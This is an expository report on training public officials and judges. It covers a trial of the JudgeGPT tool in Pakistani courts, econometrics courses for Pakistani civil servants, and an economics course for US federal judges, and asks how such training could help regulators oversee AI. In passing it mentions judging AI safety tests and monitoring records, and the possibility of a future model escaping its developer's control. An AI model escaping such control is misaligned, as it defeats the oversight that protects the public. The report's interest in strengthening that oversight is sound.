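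The paper's estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50 relies on the same 33% gain. It assumes that eight judges with the tool could replace ten without it, and it leaves out the labour costs of building and maintaining the system. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe any reduction in staff or budgets.

### Appeals and the quality of rulings

A court could resolve more cases by deciding them badly, so Mehmood and colleagues checked the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which averaged about 19. They estimated a fall of about 0.2 at median exposure to JudgeGPT. This decline could easily be due to chance, but the figures show no sign of a large increase in appeals.

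Appeals are only a rough proxy for the quality of rulings. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may accept a wrong ruling, while a rich company may appeal against a correct one. The figures also count appeals within the district courts and don't show who won. Mehmood and colleagues note that it may be years before they can study how often higher courts reverse these rulings. If AI makes weak judgments more convincing, appeals could also fall because losers miss the flaws.

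The other measure of quality was the text of the rulings. The registration specified a random sample of 50 judgments from each judge before and after the training. Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise judgments from its lower courts, so the judges submitted rulings through the course instead. The main quality analysis covers only 259 of the 1,559 judges, and they may have submitted their better work.

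GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, compared earlier and later rulings by the same judge. It rated the later ruling better about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42% of the time for the control group. The evidence that this difference is more than chance is weak. Unexpectedly, the model usually rated the control group's rulings worse after their course on technology and law than before it. The course probably didn't make their rulings worse, so the choice of rulings may have affected both figures.

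Two Pakistani lawyers checked the AI model's grading by comparing 90 pairs of rulings themselves. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the model about 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But an AI grader may prefer writing that resembles its own, and JudgeGPT increased the share of text that a detector classified as AI-generated.

The rulings showed no clear change in length, readability, or bias concerning women or religion. An appendix to the paper includes a warning that giving judges AI without targeted training may reduce the quality of their opinions. The warning may be sensible, but the trial's results don't support it. The estimate for judges with access and the generic course is of better rulings, though it is too imprecise to mean much.

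### Using AI and overseeing it

Nearly all the results from the JudgeGPT trial, such as logins, prompts and resolved cases, are about using AI. They don't show whether a judge could assess AI evidence or a regulator could find the gap in a company's safety test.

The judges' move away from open-ended questions is the result closest to oversight, because they seem to have learned where an AI system's answers are hard to check. A judge who understands that might also be more careful with AI evidence from a lawyer. But the judges had been told which uses were risky, and they could follow that advice without being able to recognise a wrong answer. The researchers didn't measure how often judges opened the footnotes or caught an invented case, but they could still compare how many false or irrelevant citations each group left in the submitted rulings.

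The trial also can't show what the generic course achieved, although that course's lessons on machine learning and AI bias were closer to what an overseer needs. Every group took one of the two courses, so there was no untrained group for comparison. This design was a good way to isolate the effect of the tool, and it gave every judge some instruction.

The workshops for senior officials dealt more directly with judgement about AI, because officials had to decide whether the government should adopt it. Lower spending after a session on harms could mean that officials had learned to ask suppliers better questions, but it is just as consistent with a general dislike of AI.

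### Other registered trials

Trials in public registries have mostly tested AI tools. In Australia, Leigh and Wong planned a trial in which public servants would do fictional versions of common government tasks with and without generative AI (*Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, 2024). The trial could show whether AI makes policy work faster, but it doesn't test training.

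A trial in Sri Lanka is closer to policymaking. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (De Silva, 2026) describes a plan to give 30 officials access to an AI system that searches government documents and evaluations of development projects, while another 30 go without. Access was due to begin in September 2026 and last about a year. The researchers will survey officials about their use of evidence and look for research in the policy documents they write. With 60 people, the trial can reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.73 standard deviations or more. About 30 more officials will get both the system and training, but they are volunteers outside the randomised trial, so the effect of the training will be hard to isolate.

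The World Bank's *Training Public Servants in Government Analytics to Improve Government Administration* (2025) does test whether a course, taught online and covering the analysis of government data, improves how public organisations run. The trial is due to end in December 2026. None of these three trials tests whether officials can judge an AI developer's claims, and no such trial is known to be under way.

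## Evidence from training officials in statistics and economics

Researchers have studied courses in statistics and economics for longer than courses in AI. Two studies tracked the later exams, budget requests or court rulings of officials who took these courses. Apart from the trials in Pakistan, hardly any study of an AI course has followed officials in this way. Statistics also matters directly for overseeing AI, because an official who can't tell a good study from a bad one will struggle to judge a company's safety tests.

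Many officials struggle to judge the quality of evidence. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports experiments in which 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies gave less weight to weak evidence, such as correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. According to The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026), the size of a programme's reported effect strongly influences whether policymakers recommend it, while the evaluation method and sample size have little impact. A regulator with the same habit might be impressed that a safeguard blocked 99% of attacks and never ask how many attacks the company tried.

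### A lottery for an econometrics book

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tested whether training could change how officials use evidence. Econometrics applies statistics to economic questions, such as whether a policy caused a change or only coincided with it. The participants, whom the paper calls deputy ministers, were about 200 people entering Pakistan's elite civil service. Their average age was about 27, although the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* treats them as officials well into their careers.

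In October 2020 each trainee chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to econometrics, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book. A lottery then decided which one they got. The chance of getting the econometrics book was 60% for trainees who chose it and 15% for those who chose the self-help book. Trainees who got the econometrics book were therefore more likely to have wanted it, so Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for each person's choice. The self-help book served as a placebo, because its readers did the same amount of work without learning any econometrics.

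The trainees had a month to write two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising every chapter of their book and one applying it to their job. In March 2021 the best writers in each group won gift vouchers worth $80 to $150 and presented their essays. Each group also watched a half-hour lecture by an author of its book and discussed how to use the ideas at work. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and performance at the academy partly determines a trainee's postings.

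### What the trained officials did differently

About six months later, the econometrics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the placebo group in the academy's research methods assessment and 0.5 higher in public policy. These gains would put the average trained official ahead of about 79% and 69% of the placebo group, respectively. The academy ran the assessments for its own purposes, so the trainees had no reason to tailor their answers to the researchers. But the research methods course covered regression and hypothesis testing, which gave an advantage to people who had just studied an econometrics book.

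In May 2021 the trainees imagined running a poor district that could afford either school computer labs or a programme to treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms. They said how much public money they would spend on three kinds of evidence before deciding:

| Evidence | Placebo group's average (rupees) | Difference in econometrics group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 225,000 | +757,000 |
| Data comparing schools with and without each programme | 110,000 | −54,000 |
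| Advice from a senior official | 168,000 | No clear difference |

The econometrics group would therefore pay over four times as much for a trial and about half as much for the comparison. The second result is hard to interpret because the question already included the comparison's findings, such as 20% higher test scores in schools with computer labs. A careful reader had little reason to pay for the comparison, even if she trusted it. The sums were also hypothetical, so officials may have offered more than they would spend in practice.

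Everyone then read a short summary of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. The instructions recommended the computer labs "given IT is the future", so anyone trying to please the researchers had a reason to choose those. The share of trained officials choosing deworming still rose from 40% to 80%, while the placebo group's beliefs hardly moved. The increase came from trained officials who had expected an effect smaller than 13%, since the trial gave the others no reason to think better of deworming.

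This shows that the trained officials followed evidence from a trial, but not that they could judge the trial's quality. Experts disagree about mass deworming. *Meta-Analysis and Public Policy*, by Croke, Hicks and colleagues, found that it improved children's growth, but the paper was written in response to Cochrane reviews that recommended against treating whole populations. A well-trained official might have asked what other trials had found.

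The summary also mistakenly said that treated children got up to three more years of schooling, when the original study was about children who got two to three more years of deworming. Officials who responded to the summary were partly responding to this error. AI regulators often see a company's summary of a test before the test itself, so they would need to catch mistakes like this one.

The budget results are more impressive. Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* that, in their official duties a year after the training, the trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by a trial and recommended three times as much money. The training had no effect on funding for policies without such evidence. In the training study's registration, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) name deworming as the policy with trial evidence,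 and school and orphanage renovations as the ones without.

This is rare evidence that a course changed real decisions. However, the researchers had told everyone about the deworming policy, so the result doesn't show that trained officials looked for trials of anything else. The researchers also registered the budget outcome in December 2022, after Mehmood (2022) had announced the result in a conference abstract that June, so the registration doesn't rule out that they picked the outcome because it had worked.

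A second experiment, with 230 tax officers, could show whether the training helped officials tell strong evidence from weak. Half of the officers studied econometrics. In a separate random draw, the researchers gave some officers a summary of a randomised trial showing that reminder letters increase tax collection, and gave the rest a correlational study with the same conclusion. If the training worked as intended, trained officers should send more letters after reading about the trial but not after reading the weaker study. The researchers had collected the data by January 2023 but don't appear to have published the results.

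### Which features made the effects last

The Pakistani trainees did more than officials at a typical AI briefing, who listen, ask a few questions and go back to work. The trainees read a whole book, explained it in writing, applied it to their own jobs and came back to it three months later, knowing that the grade could affect their careers. About 90% of them took part.

Voluntary courses lose far more people. Márquez and Scartascini studied a free 16- to 20-hour online course in behavioural economics for Latin American officials in *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026). Of the 1,410 people who registered, 399 started and 202 finished. Officials with more than 15 years' experience were less likely to finish than those with none, so a similar course for senior regulators might have an even lower completion rate.

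The Pakistani trial doesn't prove that hard work makes the effects last, because the placebo group worked just as hard. But the reading and writing seem to have had an effect by themselves. Four months after getting their books, and before the lectures, the econometrics group rated the importance of quantitative evidence about 0.9 points higher than the placebo group on a five-point scale. After the lecture and discussion the gap was 1.5 points, but the researchers measured it the same day, so nobody knows how much of the extra gain lasted.

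Much shorter training can also have some effect. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) describes a trial with 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The politicians signed up for a time slot without knowing whether they would get a two-hour course on using evidence or one on citizens' assemblies. Compared with the course on citizens' assemblies, the evidence course raised politicians' statistical literacy and their willingness to pay for evidence. But political constraints still influenced how they used evidence.

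Researchers have to vary the parts of a course to find out which ones matter. J-PAL's *Teaching the Tax Man* describes a pilot in Tanzania that gives trainee tax officials different modules on technical knowledge, integrity or communication, and compares how much tax they later collect.

### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

The longest follow-up comes from the United States, where the law professor Henry Manne's Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught economics to sitting judges from 1976 to 1998. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended. The basic course lasted two weeks. Business and conservative foundations paid much of the cost, including the judges' stay at a beach hotel. The lecturers included Milton Friedman, who favoured free markets, and Paul Samuelson, who was more liberal. Judges from both parties praised the course, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg described the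 teaching as intense.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated how the course affected judges' decisions. Comparing judges who attended with judges who never did would be misleading, because the two groups already differed. Ash and colleagues instead compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues who attended in other years. In simplified form, their model is:

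judge's vote = judge's own average + court's average that year + γ × (1 if the judge has attended, 0 if not)

Suppose a judge votes against government agencies in 40% of cases before the course and 60% after it, while the rate among the comparison judges on her court rises from 40% to 44%. The estimated effect, γ, is 16 percentage points. This comparison is more credible because courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so attending the course shouldn't change which cases a judge hears. It also helps that the organisers admitted judges in order of application, so when a course was full, some had to wait for a later one.

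After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, and their sentences got roughly 20% longer, although the estimate for sentence length is less reliable.

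Ash and colleagues discuss several objections to these results:

- Judges may have been changing before they attended. Votes on regulation were already following a different trend in the three years before the course, so judges who were becoming more conservative may have chosen that moment to sign up. Ash and colleagues reply that the earlier trend disappears in several reasonable versions of the analysis while the effect of the course remains. They accept that they can't fully rule the objection out.
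- The comparison group includes judges who had already taken the course. If its effect grew over time, this would distort the estimates. Their checks suggest that the problem affects only a small part of the data.
- The regulatory result depends on the weighting. It holds when each judge's year counts equally but not when every case does. Ash and colleagues reply that it survives when they limit the most extreme weights.
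- The result for economic language disappears when judges who never attended join the comparison. Ash and colleagues think those judges were learning economics elsewhere. The results for regulation and prison survive this change.

The 2024 version of *Ideas Have Consequences* finds little evidence that economic language spread from judges who took the course to colleagues who sat with them, and its results on competition law are mixed. The 2017 version had reported such a spread, and a later draft said that the course led to laxer enforcement of competition law. The remaining findings on regulation are fairly strong for a study without a randomised trial, but they don't isolate the effect of the two weeks of teaching, because the organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and some judges later took advanced courses.

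### Better judgement or a school of thought

A judge who starts voting against regulators more often may have become better at spotting bad regulations, or may have come to distrust regulation. To tell which, researchers would need to know which agency decisions were sound.

Several details suggest that the judges adopted a school of thought. They used no more statistical language after the course, and possibly less. Other judges didn't cite their opinions more often. The increase in prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes, where it could have been due to chance. Friedman wanted to legalise drugs, so judges may have picked up their teachers' political views along with their methods. Economics alone doesn't imply harsher sentences, since prison is expensive and prisoners can't do their usual jobs.

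Ash and colleagues also cite some evidence on the other side, a 2011 study by Baye and Wright, which found that parties were less likely to appeal against competition rulings by judges with economics training. That could mean the rulings were better, but losing parties may also decide not to appeal when a ruling is merely more persuasive. Someone who thinks American agencies regulated too much in the 1980s could also reasonably see the change in votes as an improvement.

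The course could have this effect without teaching anything inaccurate. Ash and colleagues say it stayed within mainstream economics and argue that its rigour made it more persuasive. But George Priest, who taught on the course, observed that the liberal economists were given harmless topics such as supply and demand. The same could happen in a course that an AI company funds.

Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the econometrics course also promoted a school of thought. Its central lesson is easier to defend, because random assignment removes differences that can mislead a simple comparison. In *Altruism in governance*, the same team (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports that training junior ministers in the usefulness of empathy increased their altruism by at least 0.4 standard deviations. Officials seem to learn what a demanding course teaches, so organisers need to be confident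 that the content is worth learning.

### What could carry over to AI

Of what this training covers, the statistical methods should carry over best to overseeing AI. A standard error works the same way for a benchmark score as for the estimated effect of a school programme, and a test of whether a model helps novices needs a comparison group, just as a deworming trial does. These methods will probably be as useful in 2030 as they are now.

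However, people don't always apply a method outside the subject in which they learned it. Márquez and Scartascini randomly assigned officials to take a test before or after their behavioural economics course. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, or about 1.3 more right answers out of six. One question was about lily pads that double in area every day and cover a lake in 48 days. Of those tested before the course, 50% knew that the lily pads would cover half the lake after 47 days, compared with 69% of those tested afterwards, although the course gave no structured practice in such puzzles. That is encouraging for lessons on the pace of AI progress. But the officials tested afterwards did no better on a question that required them to calculate how many lives two health programmes would save on average. They also took the test as soon as they finished the course,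 and the results include only people who completed it.

Facts about AI are less suited than research methods to a course that people remember for years, because they go out of date sooner. The academy in Pakistan could still test trainees on research methods months after the econometrics course, since the right answers hadn't changed. But if an official learned in April 2026 that no AI model had been shown to break into a well-secured network on its own, that knowledge was out of date by December.

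Short updates may be a better way to teach facts like these. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2020), researchers told Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. This alone made their governments 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. An AI update would usually be harder to act on, because it rarely comes with a simple, cheap policy that officials can copy. Current facts could also go in a reference sheet that an expert office keeps up to date. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that decision aids helped policymakers while they had them but didn't seem to teach them anything lasting. The lack of lasting learning matters little for facts that go out of date within months.

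The econometrics course also benefited from broad agreement among economists that a well-run trial is better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation, and the trainees could learn that ranking from one short book. An AI course would lack this advantage, because AI experts have no comparable agreement about how much a failed attack, a clean monitoring record or a model's written reasoning should reassure a regulator. An official who had learned only to prefer randomised trials might also wait for one where none is possible, for example to find out whether a future model would escape its developer's control.

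Graded essays would suit new civil servants at an AI regulator, because the regulator can make the course part of their training. Legislators and judges are unlikely to accept grades, but the Manne course shows that hundreds of busy judges will give up two weeks for teaching they enjoy and respect. To test whether either group's learning had lasted, examiners would have to write new questions about models released after the course.
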